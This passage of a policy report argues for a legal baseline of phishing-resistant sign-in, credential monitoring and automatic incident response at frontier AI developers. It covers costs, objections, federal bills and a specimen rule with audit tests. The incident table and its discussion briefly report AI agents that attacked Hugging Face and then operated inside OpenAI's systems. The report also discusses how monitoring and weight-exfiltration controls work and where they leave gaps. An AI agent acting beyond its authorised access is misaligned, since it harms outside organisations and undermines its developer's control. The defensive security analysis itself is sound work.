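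The timing weakens this evidence of self-discipline. OpenAI's reported shift came the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic searched its old evaluations only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic also describes its roadmap targets as public goals, not hard commitments. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns of "powerful incentives in favor of little to no action". That seems too strong for the leading companies in late 2026, but it may well describe what happens once attention fades. The premise holds in a weaker form: developers will adopt the basic measures, but without outside checks they will leave gaps in those measures and can abandon them unnoticed.

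### What the measures would have stopped

MFA defeats most attempts to use stolen passwords, and credential monitoring and incident response can shorten an intrusion. A harder test is whether the three measures would have helped in known incidents at AI developers and the organisations that work with them.

| Incident | MFA | Credential monitoring | Automatic response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacker in OpenAI's internal messaging system, 2023 | Unknown, because the way in is not public | Unknown | Unknown |
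| METR's stolen API key, March 2026 | No; the key needed no sign-in | Yes, through spending alerts | Yes, through a spending cap |
| Anthropic's contractor key, found in April 2026 | No, for the same reason | Probably, if it covered contractors | Little; people needed only 90 minutes once they knew |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Unlikely; the agents were already inside | Partly, if it covered agents | Yes, for the later activity inside OpenAI |
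| Recorder in OpenAI's conference room, September 2026 | No | No | No |

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) would not clearly have stopped any of the five incidents, which is a serious problem for anyone who presents it as the main solution. However, attacks that MFA blocks rarely make the news, and the largest developers already use it, so the remaining incidents are of other kinds. The five incidents are therefore also consistent with MFA working very well.

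The table suggests that a new rule would add most if it covered machine credentials and agents. These were the problem in three of the five cases, and a law that covered only the accounts of human employees would miss all three. The third premise is therefore true of a rule that covers machine credentials, contractors and agents, but doubtful for one that copies an ordinary office security policy.

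### What a rule would cost

Belfield argues that complying with frontier AI regulation would cost a small fraction of what it costs to build a model, but he gives no figures. The estimate below is for a developer with 5,000 employees, and every input is an assumption.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware keys | Two per person at $50 each, replaced every five years | $0.1 million |
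| Time spent signing in | One extra minute per working day, at $200 an hour | $3.8 million |
| Monitoring software and searches for stolen logins | Flat fee | $3 million |
| Response team on duty at all hours | 12 people at $400,000 each | $4.8 million |
| Mistaken lockouts | 100 at $20,000 each | $2 million |
| Outside audit | Flat fee | $1 million |
| Total | | $14.7 million |

The measures' yearly cost would be less than 0.05% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026. If a serious breach does $1 billion of damage to the company and everyone else, the measures would recover their cost by lowering the yearly chance of one by about 1.5 percentage points. That is equivalent to preventing one such breach every 68 years at each developer, or one about every seven years across ten developers.

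That seems achievable, though nobody has data that could confirm it. The estimate also overstates what a law would cost a company that already takes most of these measures, since it would pay only for the audit and for closing its remaining gaps. The benefit would be smaller too, because it would come only from closing those gaps. The result could look much worse if officials demanded thousands of pages of evidence or if automatic responses kept interrupting training runs, so the fourth premise depends more on how the law is drafted than on what the measures cost.

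### "Developers already do this"

An argument against a legal requirement succeeds only if it rules out every sensible version of that requirement. The argument that developers already take these measures comes closest to doing so.

The strongest objection to a legal requirement accepts that the measures are good. It holds that if the leading developers already take most of them, a law would change little except that security engineers would spend time collecting screenshots for auditors. A 200-person security team that spent 5% of its hours on paperwork would lose the equivalent of ten engineers.

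The objection that companies already have security policies is a good one against a law that only requires a written policy. It is weaker against a law that requires tests for accounts and keys the policy's controls miss, since Anthropic's own disclosures show that some are missed. A law would also bind developers that publish little and new ones that no industry body has reached, and it would stop a company from quietly dropping a measure when money is short. If independent tests found no gaps at any covered developer for several years, the objection would hold against this kind of law too, and the legislature should repeal it.

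The leading companies don't reject regulation on these grounds. OpenAI has asked governments to require developers to secure their systems, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that mandating security practices through procurement or regulatory powers might eventually be appropriate. Anthropic now supports what it calls a "regulatory ladder", in which requirements increase with risk.

### "A basic list gives false comfort"

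Nevo writes that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. Critics can use this to build a strong case that a legal requirement could leave the country less safe against the attackers it fears most. They can argue that a company that passes an inspection will tell its board and customers it is secure, that lawmakers will consider the problem solved, and that managers will move money from hard problems, such as spies among the staff, to the items an inspector checks.

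Requiring a baseline carries a real danger, but so does leaving developers without one, which exposes them to states as well as criminals because states use stolen logins too. Basic security also has to come before advanced security, because an isolated network gives little protection if an attacker can guess an administrator's password.

The false-comfort objection refutes the claim that a baseline is enough. It is also a reason to oppose any law that would shield developers from further duties or lawsuits once they met the baseline. A legislature can reduce the false comfort by requiring each developer to state which attackers it does not expect to stop. Anthropic already states that it does not expect its protections to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

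### "Fixed rules age quickly"

Anthropic included specific lists of controls for future models in earlier versions of its policy but has since replaced them, and it says it has found such lists "overly rigid". NIST has also had to drop the simple phone tap from its sign-in rules. Attackers are getting faster too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. A legislature that needs two years to amend a law can't keep up with that pace, and an outdated requirement may force companies to maintain a weak method alongside a better one.

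However, requirements for the three measures would go out of date at different rates. A law that named a particular brand of key or detection software would soon be outdated, but a rule that a fake website must not be able to relay the proof of identity would have made sense ten years ago and probably still will in ten years. Detection methods and response times change faster, so a regulator should be able to revise the requirements for those.

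Relying entirely on general goals would make compliance harder to judge. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk mitigation may be very different from another's. An inspector can check within a day whether a server accepts a password alone, but two experts can argue for months about whether security is "adequate". The objection to specific rules is therefore a reason to fix a few properties in law and leave the technology open, rather than to have no rule.

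### "Small developers bear more of the cost"

Some security costs grow with the number of employees, while others hardly change. A company with 50 people can buy two hardware keys for each of them for $5,000. But a response team that keeps two people on duty around the clock needs about 12 staff, whatever the company's size. Together, the team and the audit would cost $5.8 million a year, which is 58% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 million and about 0.02% for Anthropic. A rule that applied to everyone could drive out small companies and leave the market to the firms that helped write the rule.

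In its policy, Anthropic calls for efforts to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Belfield proposes a threshold based on the computing power used in training, since only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. This works as long as larger training runs produce more dangerous models, but it works less well when a small company builds on a stolen or freely available model, or finds a much cheaper training method.

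A uniform rule therefore fails, but a graded one could work. Almost any company that trains its own models can afford hardware keys and short-lived credentials. Small developers could share an incident response team or buy the service from a security firm, and only companies above a threshold would need their own team. However, a shared team or outside firm would be a new supplier whose compromise would expose many clients, as the Okta breach did.

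### "Disclosure helps attackers"

Public compliance reports could show every intelligence service which developers are weakest and where each one's gaps are. For example, an attacker who knew that Anthropic checked only 0.2% of some traffic would know to hide in that traffic. Anthropic considers this risk serious enough to withhold details of how someone could disable its monitoring, partly to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. Even confidential reports carry a risk, because a regulator that collects them from ten developers becomes a more valuable target than any one of those developers.

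This is a strong argument against publishing detailed security reports, but regulators can inspect without publishing. Developers already share such details with a fairly large number of people. Anthropic gives its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and its policy provides for outside reviewers who would see nearly everything. A few vetted inspectors would add little to that exposure. They could examine the most sensitive records on the company's premises and take away only the result of the inspection.

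The public could still learn the basic rule and whether each company passed. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that every frontier developer must use hardware keys, and may choose another target. Publishing a failed result could help attackers, so it should stay confidential until the company has had time to fix the weakness, with a deadline so that the secrecy doesn't become permanent.

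### "Governments miss their own standards"

A practical objection to a legal requirement is that the government may not be able to enforce it well. US agencies have had detailed rules, auditors and years of warning, yet most of those audited still missed a logging deadline in 2023. If the government can't find all the accounts on its own networks, it may not be able to judge whether a developer has found all of its own. It would also have to hire inspectors from the same small pool of experts that developers recruit from, at much lower pay. Companies would then probably satisfy the rule with documents that inspectors aren't qualified to question.

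The agencies' record does not suggest that the measures are useless, and developers with newer systems should find them easier to adopt. The agencies' failures are public because agencies have specific duties that auditors can check. Nobody can produce a similar figure for AI developers, whose record might be better or worse.

The agencies' experience does count against an ambitious rule. A regulator with 20 inspectors could test sign-in, machine credentials and response times at ten companies, but could not assess a thousand controls at each. The regulator should meet the same requirements before it collects any information from developers, because an intruder in its systems could learn where every developer is weak.

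## How a requirement could be written, checked and enforced

US power companies, hospitals, chemical plants and defence contractors must already follow security rules, and many broke them for years. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied such rules for RAND in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* to see what would suit AI developers.

The study compared what it describes as seven US regimes, although it lists eight. It also included interviews in early 2025 with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Few interviewees worked at an AI developer, and some officials declined to be interviewed because a new administration had just taken office. Companies under these regimes also publish little about how well their defences work. The study can therefore show where companies failed to follow the rules, but not which regime stops the most attacks.

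### How security rules have failed elsewhere

| Regime | What went wrong | What a rule for AI developers would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity grid | An industry body ran voluntary standards that some companies ignored, until Congress gave it power to impose penalties in 2005 | Legal force |
| Health records | The regulator relied on companies' self-assessments, and its first audits found that many lacked basic safeguards | Independent checks |
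| Defence contractors | Companies confirmed their own compliance, and audits in 2019 found some without MFA | Independent checks |
| Payment cards | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates | Tests of the auditors |
| Chemical plants | The regulator left its cybersecurity guidance unchanged for over a decade, and its legal authority expired in 2023 | Regular revision and lasting authority |
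| Federal cloud services | Approvals took so long that some agencies used unapproved services | Enough staff |

The health regulator also ran short of people. Its investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose sharply.

Frontier developers have far better security teams than a small clinic, so an audit would probably find fewer gaps. But self-certification cannot reveal a gap that the company doesn't know about, and a company can believe that MFA covers every account and be wrong, as Microsoft and UnitedHealth were.

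The regimes also differ in how much they prescribe. A prescriptive rule specifies the measure a company must take, while an outcome-based rule specifies the result and lets the company choose the means. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that prescriptive rules were easier to follow, but other interviewees found them too rigid. For example, a rule that every site with dangerous chemicals needs a fence makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where better locks on the building would do more. Sign-in suits a prescriptive rule because it works in much the same way at every developer. Incident response depends more on each company's systems, so the rule should set the required result and the time limit.

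Regulators in these sectors rarely impose their heaviest penalties, and they usually give a company time to carry out a repair plan. That is reasonable when a gap does little harm in the meantime. But if the gap is an open route to model weights, the plan should require the developer to close it immediately, even if the permanent fix takes months.

### Four ways to organise the duty

Mitch and colleagues propose four models and rate each one. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

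| Model | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates a body in the Commerce Department that inspects high-risk developers, tests their defences and can suspend operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet security standards before agencies may use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
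| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, and outside auditors check the members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with collaboration | Government shares intelligence and offers penetration tests and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

The high compliance rating for government standards depends on the regulator having enough money and staff. The health and chemical regimes were also government-led, and both had serious failures. Authorisation for federal use has the same limits as any contract condition. Industry certification works better for payment cards than it would for AI, because a shop that loses the right to take cards loses much of its trade, while an uncertified AI developer might lose very little.

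Government enforcement suits the three baseline measures because its main drawback is cost, and a short list of basic measures costs little. Enforcement is also compatible with collaboration, since a regulator could enforce the baseline while an intelligence agency warned developers about the groups trying to break in.

### New York's rule for financial companies

New York has required MFA at many private companies since 2018. Its rule, 23 NYCRR 500, covers banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. At first, it required MFA mainly for people who connected to a company's internal network from outside. The department broadened the rule in 2023, and since November 2025 most covered companies have needed MFA for anyone who uses any of their information systems.

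The rule does not require phishing-resistant methods. A company's chief information security officer may approve an equally secure alternative in writing, but must review that decision every year. The officer and the company's top executive also sign an annual statement either certifying that the company complied or acknowledging where it did not. Larger companies also need independent audits, central logs and software that watches devices for unusual activity, though the software does not have to be able to contain an intruder.

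Several of the department's penalties have involved missing MFA:

| Company | Intrusion | Penalty | Where MFA was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Securities | 2018 to 2020 | $3 million, 2021 | Parts of the company's systems, including email |
| EyeMed | 2020 | $4.5 million, 2022 | A mailbox that nine employees shared |
| Healthplex | 2021 | $2 million, 2025 | An employee's email account |
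| PayPal | 2022 | $2 million, 2025 | Customer accounts |

Because the rule named MFA, the department could prove these failures more easily, without having to argue about what counts as reasonable security. National Securities and EyeMed had both certified that they complied, which is further evidence against relying on signed certifications.

In all four cases, however, intruders got in before the department penalised the gap, and in three the penalty came two years or more after the intrusion. A late fine can still push other insurers to check their mailboxes for similar gaps, but for model weights, a regulator needs to find the gap before a thief does. The penalties also reflect only failures, so they don't show how many intrusions the rule has prevented.

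### What three federal bills would fix in law

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, in the U.S. Senate in December 2024. The bill would have required CISA to develop or identify cybersecurity standards for protecting "model weights and other sensitive information" (section 7). Developers would have had to follow those standards (section 8) or face fines of up to $1 million a day (section 9). The phrase "other sensitive information" could have covered source code and research insights, which most of the security duties in the state AI laws leave out.

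The bill set a one-year deadline for several other standards but none for these, so developers could have waited indefinitely for a rule to follow. It also covered only models "accessible to users in the United States". A developer could have argued that an unreleased model was not covered, even though a rival may want its weights most. And because the bill had no revenue threshold and applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, a company of ten people could have faced the same duties as OpenAI.

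CISA could have based its standards on existing guidance. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers protect unreleased weights with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, or a rough equivalent such as the high-impact baseline in SP 800-53. Copying that baseline unchanged would carry over its gaps on automatic containment and machine credentials. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that AI systems may need controls beyond existing guidance, and suggests that regulators draw on national security experts to specify them.

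H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers publish and follow. Each framework would have to cover incident response and cybersecurity for non-public weights. The under secretary might be able to require hardware keys, but the bill leaves unclear whether "minimum requirements" can include specific measures or only topics for a framework to cover. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and developers' lawyers would likely cite that description to oppose a requirement for a specific measure.

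The bill is much clearer about reporting. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to model weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill would require a report even if nobody was hurt. But its definition covers access to the weights and not use of the model, so the misuse of Anthropic's contractor key would probably not have had to be reported.

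The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October 2026, would have NIST and industry write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation, according to MeriTalk. It would create no duties for developers. NIST would have to publish the standards within a year of finishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing them.

| | S. 5616 | FRONTIER Act | AI Cyber Defense Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
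| Who would have duties | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a covered model above 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties starting at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | NIST only |
| Does it name the three measures? | No | No | Not in the reported terms |
| Who checks | A new federal office, which could verify companies' reports | A yearly outside auditor, and licensed assessors for the largest developers | Nobody |
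| Largest ordinary fine | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day | None |
| Status in December 2026 | Lapsed in January 2025 | In a House committee, with a rewrite under way | In a House committee |

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by 1 December his co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. Both House bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Trahan would be in a stronger position to introduce her own version.

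Her rewrite would override only weaker state laws, whereas the July version would stop states from adding new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Sign-in methods are not on that list, so it is unclear whether the July version would let a state require hardware keys.

### A standard for the higher tiers

A baseline can't stop the most capable states. A legislature could add a higher tier for developers that need protection from them, and base it on work already under way. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a standard for RAND's highest security level. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

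The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, which means it keeps NIST's controls word for word, adds guidance and fills in some of the values that NIST leaves open. For example, one NIST control requires an organisation to prevent data from being smuggled out but does not specify how. The overlay adds that hardware must cap the rate at which data can leave the zone that holds the weights, so that stealing them would take too long even if nobody noticed.

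Choosing the cap involves a trade-off. If copying a terabyte should take at least a year, the limit is

10^12 bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 32 kilobytes per second,

or about 5,000 words per second for everything that leaves the zone. To stay within such a limit, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers and combining experimental results before they cross the boundary. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. That could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, and the draft lists this as an open question.

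The network also has no connection to the outside world, and each weight zone sits in a single building. Programmers cannot write and run code interactively inside it. If the developer classes an operation on the weights as critical, two people must approve it. Private companies may not be able to vet their staff well enough for this level, and the draft leaves open whether governments would have to help.

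The draft's section on identity covers how AI chips verify each other's identity but not how staff sign in. This first version includes only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, and relies on existing high-security standards for the rest. A law with a higher tier would therefore have to start some duties before a model crosses a danger threshold, because a developer that began planning its building only then would be years late.

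Regulators could use the overlay format for the baseline too. They could add phishing resistance to NIST's MFA control and a time limit to its control on automatic action against suspicious events. Auditors already know these controls, so they would only need to learn the additions.

### A specimen rule

The rule below is an illustration. No legislature or standards body has adopted it, and a regulator would need to test its numbers with developers before adopting the rule.

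The requirement covers companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Its "covered systems" are those from which someone could read, copy or change non-public weights, source code or research records, and those that issue credentials for them. The duties extend to contractors and to suppliers that hold copies of this material. The requirement does not cover ordinary customer accounts.

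**Sign-in.** A first attempt might read:

> At least 99.9% of employee accounts must use phishing-resistant MFA.

A company could meet this and still have a few accounts with only a password. It could leave out contractors altogether, because they are not employees, and keep weaker fallback methods for everyone else. An amended version closes these gaps:

> Every covered system must require phishing-resistant authentication when a person signs in. No fallback or recovery method may be weaker. People must sign in on a computer that the developer manages, and anyone who can copy or change model weights must use a key that cannot leave its hardware.

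An auditor who checks a random sample of accounts will probably miss a rare gap. If ten of 10,000 accounts are weak, a sample of 100 misses all ten about 90% of the time (0.99^10). The auditor would have to check about 2,600 accounts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It is easier to scan the network for every entry point and try to log in to each with only a password.

**Credential monitoring.** The obvious wording sets a deadline for cancelling stolen credentials:

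> Developers must monitor continuously for compromised credentials and cancel 95% of them within one hour of discovery.

A company that searches once a month can meet this, because the clock doesn't start until it finds something. If it finds 200 leaked keys in a year, it may also leave ten of them working, including one that opens the weight store. The amended wording starts the clock earlier and removes the percentage:

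> Developers must cancel every exposed credential within two hours of its appearance in their code, files or messages, or in data held by their monitoring firm. Each program and agent must have its own identity and use credentials that expire within one hour.

The auditor can test this by planting decoy keys. If the developer cancels all 60 decoys planted in a year on time, the auditor can be 95% confident that the developer cancels at least 95% of such leaked keys on time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05). The auditor should choose where to plant the decoys, because otherwise the developer may watch its code closely and ignore its chat rooms.

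**Automatic response.** An average response time looks like a sensible target:

> Software must contain serious incidents within five minutes on average.

Suppose a company runs ten drills. Its software contains nine of the simulated incidents in ten seconds each and takes 45 minutes over the tenth. The average is 4 minutes 39 seconds, so the company passes, yet a thief with a fast connection could have copied a terabyte of weights three times during the slow one. The company could also decide that hardly any incident is "serious". The amended wording names the events and limits every response:

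> Software must act within 60 seconds when a session moves to an unknown device, a program uses a credential outside its assigned job, an offline test environment connects to the internet, or a transfer from the weight store exceeds its limit. It must end the session or revoke the credential, cut the outside connection and freeze every agent in the same job. Restarting requires a recorded cause and two people's approval.

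A developer breaks this rule if it fails a drill. A successful attack of a new kind is not by itself a violation, because punishing every successful intrusion would give companies a reason to hide intrusions. The two-person requirement applies only to restarting. NIST warns about using two-person approval where an immediate response is necessary.

The table gives the remaining terms.

| | Sign-in | Credential monitoring | Automatic response |
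| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Everyone who can sign in to a covered system | Every credential that opens a covered system, including those of agents | Covered systems and all environments where agents run tests |
| Test | Attempts to enter with a password, a code or a call to the help desk | 60 decoys a year, in places the auditor chooses | Unannounced drills for each named event, some at night and at weekends |
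| Pass mark | No attempt succeeds | The developer cancels every decoy within two hours | Software finishes every containment within 60 seconds |
| Permitted exceptions | An old system that cannot use hardware keys, for up to 90 days, if it is isolated and cannot reach weights | Up to 24 hours if cancelling a key would interrupt a customer service, provided it works only on known machines | A person decides on long training halts and mass lockouts, where a mistake costs too much |
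| Evidence | Central sign-in settings, and the company's account list beside a fresh network scan | Times of planting and cancellation, and failed attempts to use each decoy afterwards | Time-stamped logs stored where agents cannot change them, and a record of every restart |

A developer could meet all of these requirements and still lose research insights to a dishonest employee or a hidden microphone. The list of events will go out of date as attackers learn to avoid the events on it, so the regulator should review it every year. The statute can set the required results and leave the numbers to regulation, with a deadline for the regulator's first version to avoid repeating the gap in S. 5616.

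### Auditors, inspectors and fines

Private auditors could do most of the testing, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. The bill would bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer would still choose and pay its auditor. Honest testers can also miss things, as the payment card regime shows. A regulator can check auditors by arranging with a few senior people at a developer to create a harmless weakness, such as a test account that accepts a password, and seeing whether the auditor finds it.

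The bill's yearly audit would check only whether a developer follows its own framework. The largest developers it covers would also need a licensed assessor to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework is good enough. A baseline would make both checks easier, because the auditor and the assessor could compare each developer with the same minimum.

Fines have to be large enough to matter even though inspectors won't find every gap. Suppose closing a gap costs $2 million and there is a 20% chance that an inspector will find it. A company that thinks only about money will close the gap if the fine is above

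$2 million ÷ 0.2 = $10 million.

California's limit of $1 million per violation is far below that, unless the state can prove many violations. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day counts as a separate violation, so a gap that stayed open for 30 days could cost $30 million.

Daily fines can also discourage a company from looking for its own gaps, since a record of an old gap proves how long it was open. The regulator could waive the fine if the company finds the gap itself, reports it and closes it within a week. The waiver should not apply to a gap that the company has already reported and allowed to return.

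Mitch and colleagues include suspension of operations among the penalties in their government-enforced model. Stopping all of a developer's work would be so drastic that a regulator might never do it. Ordering the developer to disconnect one badly protected server from the weight store would disrupt its work much less, so officials would be more willing to do it on the day they find the problem.
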